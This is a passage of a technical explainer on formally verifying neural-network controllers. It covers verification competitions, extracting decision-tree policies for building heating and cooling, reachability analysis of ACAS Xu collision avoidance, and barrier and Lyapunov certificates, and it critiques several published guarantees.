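- One set of networks predicts how long an aircraft component will last. Its properties include monotonicity, which means that moving an input in one direction must never move the prediction the wrong way. Seven programs settled all 62 cases, with 45 proofs and 17 violations.
- Another set includes networks that estimate the size of database results or choose the quality of a video stream. Some of its properties compare the outputs for two inputs and require the larger input to give the larger output. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the set.
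- A third set predicts settings for an electricity grid from up to 402 inputs. The properties limit how far the predictions may break physical constraints, such as the capacity of a power line. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 68 of 69 cases.

A new set of 50 cases, "monotonic ACAS Xu", was available only in the new version of VNN-LIB. All 50 properties were false, and four programs found a counterexample for every one. The results show that verifiers can quickly find violations of such properties, but they don't show how well verifiers can prove such properties when they are true.

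Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, most likely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none in the main part of the competition.

Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof is harder to detect because somebody has to find a counterexample to it. In one set of 200 image-recognition cases, a program called ACT reported a proof for every case, while no other program reported more than 123. Most cases with known counterexamples had been removed from the set, so it is not a good test of whether such proofs are right.

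One remedy is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to make such proofs smaller, using a version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The tests include ACAS Xu but omit competition benchmarks that were too large for this version. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require checkable proofs from all competitors. Until then, an engineer can run two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

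Rounding is another source of error, because proofs usually assume exact numbers while computers round the result of each step. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample through the same reference software. A counterexample that missed a violation by no more than 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another program's proof. For a building, the easiest protection is to include a margin in the property, such as requiring the second chiller to add at least one kilowatt-hour, so that an error in the seventh decimal place doesn't matter.

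All of these properties concern a single decision. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for networks that control a moving system over time. The difference matters for ACAS Xu because researchers have found collisions when they included the aircraft's motion. Alpha-beta-CROWN can also check stability and barrier certificates, which concern the controlled system over many steps.

### Mapping the whole violating region

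A counterexample is one state, and engineers usually want to know how many other states violate the property. In the small example with loads up to 600 tons, a verifier might return only $x = 1.2$. An engineer could then lower the limit to 590 tons, run the verifier again and get another counterexample. It would be more useful to learn that the property fails for all loads from 550 to 600 tons.

The task is then to find the entire set of violating inputs:

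$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}$$

Some methods map the states where a network violates a property. They split the input set and keep the parts where every state is a violation. Finding the exact set of violations is harder than finding one counterexample. For a large network, the set can consist of so many small fragments that the computer runs out of memory, and nobody could interpret the result. Most methods therefore find only part of the set.

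Marzari and colleagues compare several methods on four tasks: vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and steering one aircraft to rejoin another. Coverage is the share of the violating region that a method finds.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
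| | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole balancing | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Aircraft rejoining | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
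| | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP calculates bounds, while the two ProVe methods use random samples, so their guarantees hold only with a certain probability. In the collision-avoidance task, the ProVe methods found about nine-tenths of the region in under a second, while the exact method took almost two hours.

These maps help locate where a network goes wrong. If the violations in a cooling plant cluster at low loads with three pumps running, the team can collect more data there or have the rule-based controller take over in those conditions. But a state outside the map is not necessarily safe. In the pole-balancing and landing tasks, the maps miss about a quarter of the violating region. An engineer would need an ordinary proof to show that the rest of the input set contains no violations.

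The size of the region is also a poor guide to how often the plant will enter it. Loads from 550 to 600 tons make up about 8 percent of the range from 0 to 600, but a plant might spend half the summer at those loads or never reach them. Comparing the map with the plant's logs gives a rough idea of how often the plant enters the region.

### Proofs for a building's value network

Neither the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe nor the test tasks in the survey by Marzari and colleagues include a building controller, and neither work contains a proof about a building's value network. Network size is probably not the main obstacle. BCOOLER's network has 62 inputs. The competition included a language task with 30 inputs, in which two programs settled all 1,080 cases with a limit of 20 seconds per case, and the networks for electricity grids have up to several hundred inputs.

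When the input set is wide, for example when all 50 sensor readings can vary over their full normal ranges, the bounds may be very loose and the number of pieces enormous. An engineer can make the proof easier by letting only the load and the weather vary widely, holding the other readings close to values from the logs, and repeating the proof for several typical operating conditions. This covers fewer states than the full ranges would, but still many more than a unit test.

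BCOOLER's division into towers should also help, because the verifier has few dimensions to split when a tower has few inputs. The tower for energy use will be harder to verify than the one for water flow.

The ensemble of ten networks adds some work. The mean prediction satisfies

$$\bar D(s) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} D_k(s)$$

and if $D_k(s) > 0$ for each network, the mean is positive too. The engineer can therefore run ten separate proofs of ordinary size. A failure in one network doesn't settle the matter, since the mean may still be positive. Properties that involve the standard deviation, such as the pessimistic check on water temperature, need all ten networks in a single query. Alpha-beta-CROWN can handle the necessary squares and square roots, but the query is much larger.

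Each proof applies to one set of weights, so the team would have to repeat the proofs after each daily retraining, as it did with the unit tests. That would have been infeasible when one proof took hours, but it is realistic if most take seconds. If the verifier can't settle a property in time, the team can go back to checking it with a unit test that day.

A bigger difficulty is that these properties concern predictions, whereas the building is affected by the action that the search selects. Proving that a second chiller adds energy when all other settings stay the same does not prove that the controller will run only one. The search also changes the pumps and temperatures, and some combination with two chillers might get the best score of all. To rule this out, the engineer can pick one fixed action $a_0$ that uses a single chiller and try to prove

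$$\mathrm{score}(s,a) > \mathrm{score}(s,a_0) \quad \text{for all } s \in X \text{ and all } a \text{ with two chillers}$$

where the score is the predicted energy use plus the penalty for uncertainty, and lower is better. If this holds, the search will never prefer two chillers in any state in $X$, provided that $a_0$ is always among the candidates and passes the checks on the sensor limits. The proof doesn't cover the one decision in twenty that BCOOLER makes at random. It may also fail when the controller would in fact behave well, because the best setting with one chiller changes with the weather and no single $a_0$ beats every alternative. Dividing $X$ into regions and choosing a different $a_0$ for each can solve this, but it means more proofs, each with all the other parts of the action free to vary.

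## Replacing the network with a decision tree that can be checked

Proving anything about BCOOLER's choices is hard because they come from a search over a large network's predictions. Policy extraction replaces the network and the search with a simpler program. Engineers give the trained controller many states, record the action it chooses in each, and fit a decision tree to the records. They then check the tree and use it to run the building.

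A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Each tests a single reading against a threshold, such as whether the room is at or below 20°C, and the answer determines which comparison comes next. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. The usual fitting method, CART (classification and regression trees), finds the reading and threshold that best separate records with different actions. It splits the records at that threshold, then splits each group the same way until the actions in a group agree or the tree reaches a size limit.

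Each leaf covers a box of states, because the comparisons on the way to it limit the range of the readings, and the action is the same throughout the box. A tree with 600 leaves therefore has 600 cases to check. A program can prove that a heating setpoint never exceeds 23°C just by reading the 600 actions.

### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an extraction method that addresses two weaknesses of simply copying the network's recorded choices.

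One problem is that the tree copies the network imperfectly. A small mistake can take the plant to a state that the network would have avoided and for which the tree has no training examples. Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation* that this makes heating and cooling controllers trained by imitation perform worse once they run a building. VIPER uses a remedy from an older algorithm, DAgger. It puts the tree in control, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. Bastani and colleagues repeated this 80 times for the video game Pong.

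The other weakness is that copying treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the network's own choice. Suppose that on a mild night the best pump setting has a value of −100 and the worst −101, while on a hot afternoon the values are −200 and −260. The weights are 1 and 60. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the afternoon is 60 times as likely to appear and the tree uses more of its comparisons to get it right.

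Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small problem in which agreement with the original policy is a misleading measure of performance. A policy that differs from the original in a single state loses the whole reward, while another that differs in almost every state loses less than one point.

VIPER's weights depend on differences between the estimated values of actions in the same state, and Shioda and colleagues found their critic unreliable on these differences. If a value function ignores its actions, every weight is close to zero and noise mostly determines which examples VIPER selects. The sensitivity checks are therefore useful even if engineers plan to discard the network after extracting the tree.

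In Pong, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger to reach the same score. The nodes in the table include both comparisons and leaves.

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For the 769-node tree, the researchers calculated how far the readings could change before the action might change. This took under three seconds for each of five states. On a neural-network policy, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of these states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Current verifiers would narrow that gap.

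Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree played perfectly in trials. They then used a solver to analyze the tree together with the rules of the game, and found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so extraction had introduced the fault. They added one comparison at the top of the tree, with a safer action for such states, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They could not tell whether the network had other faults. A proof about the tree covers only the tree, so it gives no assurance about the system if the network stays in control and the tree only explains its behavior.

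### How large the tree has to be

Later work tried to improve VIPER's trade-off between size and performance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MoËT, which combines several trees. MoËT agreed with the network more often than VIPER did and earned more reward, and an SMT solver can still check it. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* also checks policies made of many trees, including some for a logistics application at Airbus. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) warns that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy can perform poorly, because imitation makes poor use of the tree's few comparisons. Searching directly for a good small tree works much better.

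Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten standard control tasks. On most of the simpler tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks. For two simulated robots that run or walk, the trees got only 56 and 46 percent of the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic then removed the least-visited parts of each tree, rerunning the policy to make sure the reward did not fall too far. In a spacecraft-landing task, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78 percent of the network's reward.

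Pruning rarely visited leaves could be dangerous in a building, because they include the leaves for a heatwave or a broken chiller. Removing these would not worsen the results of a trial in ordinary weather. Ringer and Tokic point out that some rarely visited parts of a tree are crucial, but their safeguard works only if the trial includes the rare conditions.

A tree can also be easy for a program to check but too large for most engineers to read in full. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 leaves per agent.

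### A heating controller for two cities

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) tested decision-tree extraction on the heating of a simulated five-zone, 463-square-metre building, using January weather in Pittsburgh and Tucson.

The original controller uses a learned thermal model instead of an action-value function. The model predicts the room temperature 15 minutes ahead from the current temperature, the weather, the number of people and the setpoints. At each step, the controller draws 1,000 random sequences of 20 future actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Like BCOOLER, it combines a learned predictor with a search. The random draws made an earlier controller of this type erratic. In ten runs of the same simulated day, its chances of choosing heating setpoints of 15°C and 22°C were at one moment each above 10 percent.

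An and colleagues built the tree in three steps:

1. They chose the states to ask about. One run of the search took about half a second, so covering a grid with 20 intervals for each of the five continuous inputs would have taken 444 hours. They instead drew states from the building's historical data and added a little random noise to each reading.
2. They ran the search repeatedly on each state and recorded the most frequent choice as the correct one. This took 16.8 seconds per state on average.
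3. They fitted a tree with CART, without limiting its depth.

The noise was very small, with a standard deviation equal to 1 percent of the reading's own. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 8°C, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08°C. The tree's training data therefore includes almost no weather beyond what the records contain, and in a record cold spell the tree uses whatever action is in the nearest leaf. The most frequent choice can also be a poor summary of the runs. If the choice is 22°C in 30 percent of the runs and spread evenly over 15, 16, 17 and 18°C in the rest, 22°C is recorded even though most of the choices were for much less heating.

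The finished tree has to meet three criteria, for which the comfort range in winter is 20 to 23.5°C:

- If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

The two direction criteria are deliberately loose, because if a room is half a degree too warm but already cooling quickly, the lowest setpoint could make it too cold. This also weakens the guarantee. A setpoint of 18°C in a room at 17.5°C satisfies the criterion, and the room could stay two degrees too cold all day. Requiring a setpoint of at least 20°C whenever the room is below 20°C would rule this out.

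### The leaf-by-leaf check

To check the direction criteria, a program follows the path from the top of the tree to each leaf. It starts with a box containing all possible states and narrows the box at each comparison. If the final box lies outside the comfort range, the program compares the leaf's setpoint with the room temperatures in the box. If the leaf fails, the program replaces its setpoint with the middle of the comfort range.

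Consider three leaves from an imaginary tree:

| Room temperatures in the leaf | Heating setpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18°C | 21°C | Passes |
| Above 18°C, up to 19.5°C | 17°C | Fails, so the program corrects it |
| Above 19.5°C, up to 21°C | 19°C | Not checked |

The last leaf is also faulty because it sets 19°C when the room is too cold at 19.8°C. The published algorithm skips it because only part of its box lies outside the comfort range. A complete check would examine every leaf whose box overlaps the too-cold or too-warm region. An and colleagues describe their check as a 100 percent guarantee, but a guarantee requires examining all of these leaves.

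The table gives the results for both cities. CLUE is an earlier controller from the same group. Both savings are relative to the building's default rule-based controller.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected, room too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected, room too cold | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Energy saved in the month, tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
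| Energy saved in the month, CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

The 88 corrections are the best evidence for the method. About one leaf in 20 of the Tucson tree would have failed to call for heat in a room that was too cold, and the program found and fixed all of these by changing one number in each. It found no faults for rooms that were too warm, but this is weaker evidence because few leaves may apply only to temperatures above 23.5°C in January.

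An and colleagues report that the tree saved 68.4 percent more energy than CLUE and improved comfort by 14.8 percent. The energy figure is the average of 15 percent in Pittsburgh and 121 percent in Tucson, where CLUE had saved little. Over both cities together, the tree saved 37 percent more. The results cover one simulated month per city, but they show that a tree can do better than a more complicated controller. The researchers attribute this to using the most frequent choice, which removes the randomness of the search.

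The trees were probably larger than necessary. Control performance stopped improving after about 100 examples, but the trees kept growing well past that point. A tree fitted to 100 examples has at most 100 leaves, few enough that an engineer could read them in an afternoon.

### One step ahead and twenty steps ahead

An and colleagues estimated the probability of staying comfortable by sampling comfortable states, letting the tree choose a setpoint in each, and using the thermal model to predict whether the room would still be comfortable 15 minutes later. The criterion covers a longer period, but they argue that checking one step gives the same answer as checking many.

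The researchers argue that if a state leads to discomfort eventually but not in the next step, the one-step check wrongly passes it. However, the check fails the last comfortable state on the path to discomfort. They conclude that this failure replaces the missed one, so the total number of failures is correct.

A chain of two states shows the mistake. State A leads to state B, and state B leads to a room that is too cold:

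| State | Next state | One-step check | Check over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Passes | Fails |
| B | Too cold | Fails | Fails |

Both states end in discomfort, so they should count as two failures, but the one-step check counts only B. In a chain of 20 comfortable states that ends in discomfort, it finds one failure out of 20, even though all 20 states lead to discomfort. A one-step failure rate of 5.4 percent, as in Pittsburgh, could therefore correspond to any rate from 5.4 to 100 percent over 20 steps.

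The two checks agree when nothing fails. If every comfortable state leads to another comfortable state, the room never leaves the comfort range, and proofs over many steps rely on this. The argument does not apply when the figure is 94.6 percent instead of 100.

If each step had an independent 94.6 percent chance of success, the probability of staying comfortable for 20 steps, or five hours, would be

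$$0.946^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The figure for Tucson would be 37 percent. But it is unrealistic to assume the failures are independent, because weather and room temperature change slowly. If the failures cluster on a few cold mornings, most five-hour periods have none and the true probability is well above 33 percent. It could also be lower, because the sampled states come from historical data rather than from the tree's own operation, and a controller that saves energy in winter tends to keep rooms near the bottom of the comfort range, where a small error makes them too cold.

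Simulating 20 steps from each starting state would settle the question, at least under the thermal model. An and colleagues chose the one-step check for its speed, but the tree takes only 0.19 milliseconds per decision. It could make all the decisions for 10,000 five-hour simulations in about 38 seconds, and the simulations could run in parallel. Longer checks can matter in practice. *VESPA* (2026), which presents a method for verifying and repairing tree policies, reports concrete unsafe states at later steps.

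Even a 20-step estimate depends on the thermal model, which also guided the search that produced the tree. If the model overestimates how quickly the heating warms a room, the tree will start heating too late, and the check will wrongly predict that the room stays comfortable. The direction criteria do not have this problem because they involve only the tree.

### Extraction in other buildings

Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, extracted rules from a controller for the air-handling unit of a simulated office building in Turin. Every 30 minutes, the controller sets the chilled-water temperature, a chiller valve and the outdoor-air damper. They fitted a separate decision tree to each of these three settings and obtained 7, 9 and 6 rules. The table compares the trees' results for July with those of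 the original network and two of ASHRAE's standard control sequences. Violations are the total amount by which room temperatures were outside the permitted range.

| Controller | Electricity | Temperature violations |
|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 1,179 kWh | 9.9°C |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 1,146 kWh | 14.8°C |
| Network | 938 kWh | 0.6°C |
| Trees | 967 kWh | 4.1°C |

The trees used only 3 percent more electricity than the network, but their temperature violations were almost seven times as large. The researchers fitted the trees to the network's decisions in the same simulated July and assumed perfect weather forecasts, so the trees may do worse in another month. The trees never used one of their seven water-temperature rules because, once in control, they didn't reach the states it covers, though the network had.

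Razzano and colleagues did not verify the trees formally, but rules this short can be checked by reading them. The seven rules set the water to between 11 and 14°C, so the setpoint always stays within its permitted range of 4 to 15°C. In certain conditions, the tree chooses water at 12.5°C if the outdoor temperature is forecast to be above 23°C in four hours, and colder water, at 11°C, if it is not. Using warmer water before a hotter afternoon looks backwards. The forecast may be partly a substitute for the time of day, which the researchers do not list among the trees' inputs. If so, the rule could be wrong on an unusually hot morning, and an engineer should investigate it as they would a failed unit test.

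Extracting a tree can also lose nearly all of a network's benefit. Butt and colleagues fitted a tree to their best battery controller, a network that earned 568 euros on the test data, and the tree earned only 29. They had limited the tree to a depth of five and to three actions (charge, discharge and idle), whereas the network could choose any current within a range. A tree fitted to the building's existing controller did 1,420 euros worse than that controller. Butt and colleagues conclude that such trees cannot replace the networks.

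Razzano and colleagues cite a study of smart glazing in which rules matched only 60 to 65 percent of the original controller's decisions but came within about 1 percent of the controller's performance. Engineers therefore have to measure a tree's performance directly, because how often it agrees with the original controller is a poor guide to how well it performs.

The way a tree grows also affects how well it performs. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) trained trees to match the action values of a network that chooses among five power levels. Their method adds each new comparison at the leaf that differs most from the network. On 14 simulated days, trees grown this way with enough comparisons came closer to the network's reward than evenly grown trees of the same size.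 The largest trees had 31 comparisons.

Because BCOOLER retrains daily, it would need a new tree and a new check every day. A fixed set of rules needs checking only once and may keep much of the benefit. In *Extracting a transferable rule-based controller from deep reinforcement learning agents*, Piscitelli, Mele and colleagues (2026) used one set of rules for a simulated heat pump with a storage tank in eight scenarios with different climates, occupancy and tank sizes. Without retraining, the rules achieved on average 74 percent of the energy savings of networks trained for each scenario.

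BCOOLER's 12-part action is harder to handle because, if the team fitted one tree to each part, the trees might together select a high water flow and too few pumps to deliver it. BCOOLER's search can reject such a combination because it checks each action as a whole. The team could keep this safeguard by running the trees' combined action through the value network, but the controller would then depend on the network again. Properties that involve several parts of the action would also be harder to prove, since 12 trees with ten leaves each have up to $10^{12}$ combinations of leaves, although many can never occur.

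## Proving that the controlled system stays within its limits

Verifiers have proved that 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, so the aircraft is told to turn. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on the speed of both aircraft and on what the networks advise one second later. Similarly, a controller that always turns up the heating in a cold room can still leave the room cold every morning if it starts too late. To rule out such failures, a proof has to cover the controller and the physical system it controls together, over many decisions.

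### Near collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction exactly and at once, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

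The search runs backwards from the near collisions:

1. It divides all near-collision states into 1,267,200 small sets. There are 4 for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous instruction and 2 for whether the vertical separation is changing.
2. For each set, it calculates exactly which states lead there in one second.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps the ones in which they give the instruction that leads to the near collision.
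4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain, or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system is not yet active at that distance, so the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

Step 3 would involve infinitely many states, so the program first rounds each state to a grid. The program is then searching a slightly different controller, so Bak and Tran replayed what they found with the original networks.

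The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replays. In one case, the aircraft is slow and the turn comes too late. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. In a third, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause. A building controller that receives the hour as a plain number has a similar jump at midnight.

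Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so a team that ran a single batch would most likely have seen none. In those simulated failures, the controlled aircraft's speed never exceeded 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964.

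The researchers obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to networks with rounded inputs, so the real system would have to round its inputs too. It also checks positions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks.

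### A room with one heater

A proof can also run forwards, from the states in which the plant may start. Either way it needs a model of the plant:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\, \pi(x_t),\, w_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $\pi(x_t)$ is the controller's action, and $w_t$ is a disturbance, meaning anything the controller cannot choose, such as the weather.

Take a single room at temperature $T$. Without heating, it moves a tenth of the way towards the outdoor temperature $w$ in each step. The controller adds enough heat to raise the room by $8.7 - 0.3T$ degrees, so that

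$$T_{t+1} = 0.6\,T_t + 0.1\,w_t + 8.7$$

The room should stay between 20 and 26°C while the outdoor temperature varies between 0 and 10°C. Both coefficients are positive, so the coldest result comes from the coldest room in the coldest weather, and the warmest from the warmest room in the warmest weather:

| Step | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.00°C | 26.00°C |
| 1 | 20.70°C | 25.30°C |
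| 2 | 21.12°C | 24.88°C |
| 3 | 21.37°C | 24.63°C |
| Limit after many steps | 21.75°C | 24.25°C |

This is forward reachability. The program calculates a set $X_t$ for each step that contains every state the plant could be in, and the system is safe up to step $N$ if

$$X_t \cap U = \varnothing \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

where $U$ is the set of forbidden states. For a network and a complicated plant, the program can only calculate sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess usually grows with every step. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, let a small simulated robot check its own reachable set as it drove and hand over to a backup controller when the set touched an obstacle. When they looked 30 steps ahead instead of 10, the backup controller's share of the driving time rose from 27 to 32 percent. The robot reacted to obstacles earlier, but the larger sets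 also triggered unnecessary switches.

The first step in the table already proves something stronger. Every room that starts between 20 and 26°C is still in that band one step later, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after it. A set $S$ with this property is invariant:

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f\big(x, \pi(x), w\big) \in S \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

where $W$ is the assumed range of disturbances. One step is enough here because there are no exceptions, unlike in the heating trees that passed a one-step check in about 95 percent of cases.

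The proof depends on the assumed weather. At −10°C outdoors, a room at 20°C falls to 19.7°C, and if the cold lasts, it settles at 19.25°C. The band is invariant only for outdoor temperatures from −7 to 17°C. The proof also depends on the assumed heat loss. If someone leaves a window open and the room moves 15 percent of the way towards the outdoor temperature per step instead of 10 percent, a room at 20°C falls to 19.7°C even at 0°C outdoors. An engineer who doesn't know the exact heat loss can prove the property for a range of values. Here, the band remains invariant for any heat loss from 6 to 13 percent.

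The walls of a real room also store heat, so a room at 20°C may be about to cool or warm up, depending on how warm its walls are. The model then has to include the wall temperatures, and the invariant set is usually smaller than the comfort band because it leaves out states that are comfortable now but lead to a cold room whatever the controller does.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

It is often easier to prove invariance with a function that measures how far the system is from trouble. A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the permitted set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In continuous time, Li and colleagues require

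$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x)\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0$$

for some $\alpha > 0$, where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and can't cross. For a controller that acts in steps, the matching condition is $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

For the room, let $h(T) = 3 - |T - 23|$, the distance to the nearer edge of the comfort band. The room's equation can be rewritten as

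$$T_{t+1} - 23 = 0.6\,(T_t - 23) + 0.1\,(w_t - 5)$$

With $w$ between 0 and 10°C, the last term stays between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so $h(T_{t+1}) \ge 0.6\,h(T_t) + 0.7$. This satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.4$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system settles down. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink by at least a fixed share in every step:

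$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If the outdoor temperature stays at 5°C, then $V(T) = |T - 23|$ shrinks by 40 percent per step and the room converges to 23°C. Changing weather keeps pushing it away. Li and colleagues give a version for this case, in which a disturbance may add up to $\nu$ to $V$ in each step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + \nu$$

The set $V(x) \le \rho$ is then invariant as long as $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$. For the room, $\nu/\kappa = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, which gives the band from 21.75 to 24.25°C that the reachable sets approached. When it is −10°C outdoors, the disturbance is 1.5, so $\nu/\kappa = 1.5/0.4 = 3.75$, which is more than the 3 degrees available.

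With a neural network in the control loop, nobody can do this algebra by hand, so engineers propose a function, which may itself be a network, and have a verifier check the condition. Because alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, Li and colleagues use it to check that for every state in a box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, or $V$ decreases enough and the next state is still in the box. A failed check does not show that the system is unsafe, since a different function might work. If the plant model is a network trained on a building's logs, the proof applies to that network and may not hold for the building where the network is wrong.

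### A certificate for an eight-zone building

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) tried to prove invariance for a learned building controller. Their simulated building in Ben Guerir, Morocco, has eight zones served by one outdoor heating and cooling unit. Every ten minutes, a policy network takes 84 values as input and sets a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, to keep all eight zones between 20 and 26°C.

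The simulator is too complicated for a verifier, so the researchers used Lipschitz constants. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs, so that a small change in the input can change the output by at most $L$ times as much. Suppose the records contain a state very close to the current one. The next temperatures must then be close to the recorded next temperatures. The theorem adds up the possible differences from four sources in a buffer $r$:

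$$r = \sum_{i} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the Lipschitz constant for source $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a gap, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest recorded one. For the controller's action, the constant is a product of two: how strongly the temperatures react to the action, and how strongly the policy reacts to the state. The comfort band is invariant if $r$ is less than 3°C, half the width of the band, and if every recorded next temperature lies between $20 + r$ and $26 - r$. The study reports these values:

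| Source of the difference | Lipschitz constant | Gap | Contribution to $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures ($z$) | 34.6 | 0.0107°C | 0.372°C |
| The other 76 readings ($\bar z$) | 310.0 | 0.00089 | 0.277°C |
| Controller's action ($u$) | 13.5 × 8.30 | 0.00296 | 0.332°C |
| Disturbances ($w$) | 160.3 | 0.00010 | 0.016°C |
| **Total** | | | **0.997°C** |

Subtracting 0.997 from 3 gives the certified margin of 2.003°C. This calculation doesn't use the room temperatures, so the margin doesn't show that the rooms stay two degrees away from the limits. Only the theorem's second condition involves the room temperatures. With $r = 0.997$, it requires every recorded next temperature to lie between about 21.0 and 25.0°C. As evidence for this condition, Ziadi and colleagues point out that all zones stayed between 20 and 26°C for the whole simulated year, but that range is too wide to show that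 the condition holds.

The same study reports that its PPO policy (named after the training algorithm) let at least one zone leave the comfort band in 15.4 percent of time steps over a simulated year, compared with 46.6 percent for the rule-based controller. A controller with a valid proof of invariance should never leave the band once it is inside, but the certificate covers a different policy, retrained with a reward that put 99 percent of the weight on comfort. According to the study, a policy trained to save more energy operates closer to the limits and reacts more sharply, which increases both the constants and the gaps.

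The abstract reports the reduction in violations and the certified margin but omits the retraining. The first policy used 2.4 percent less energy than the rule-based controller, but the study gives no energy figure for the certified policy, so there is no evidence that this policy saves energy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues recommend reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee. Here that would mean giving the certified policy's energy use and its highest and lowest zone temperatures.

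### Gaps between recorded states

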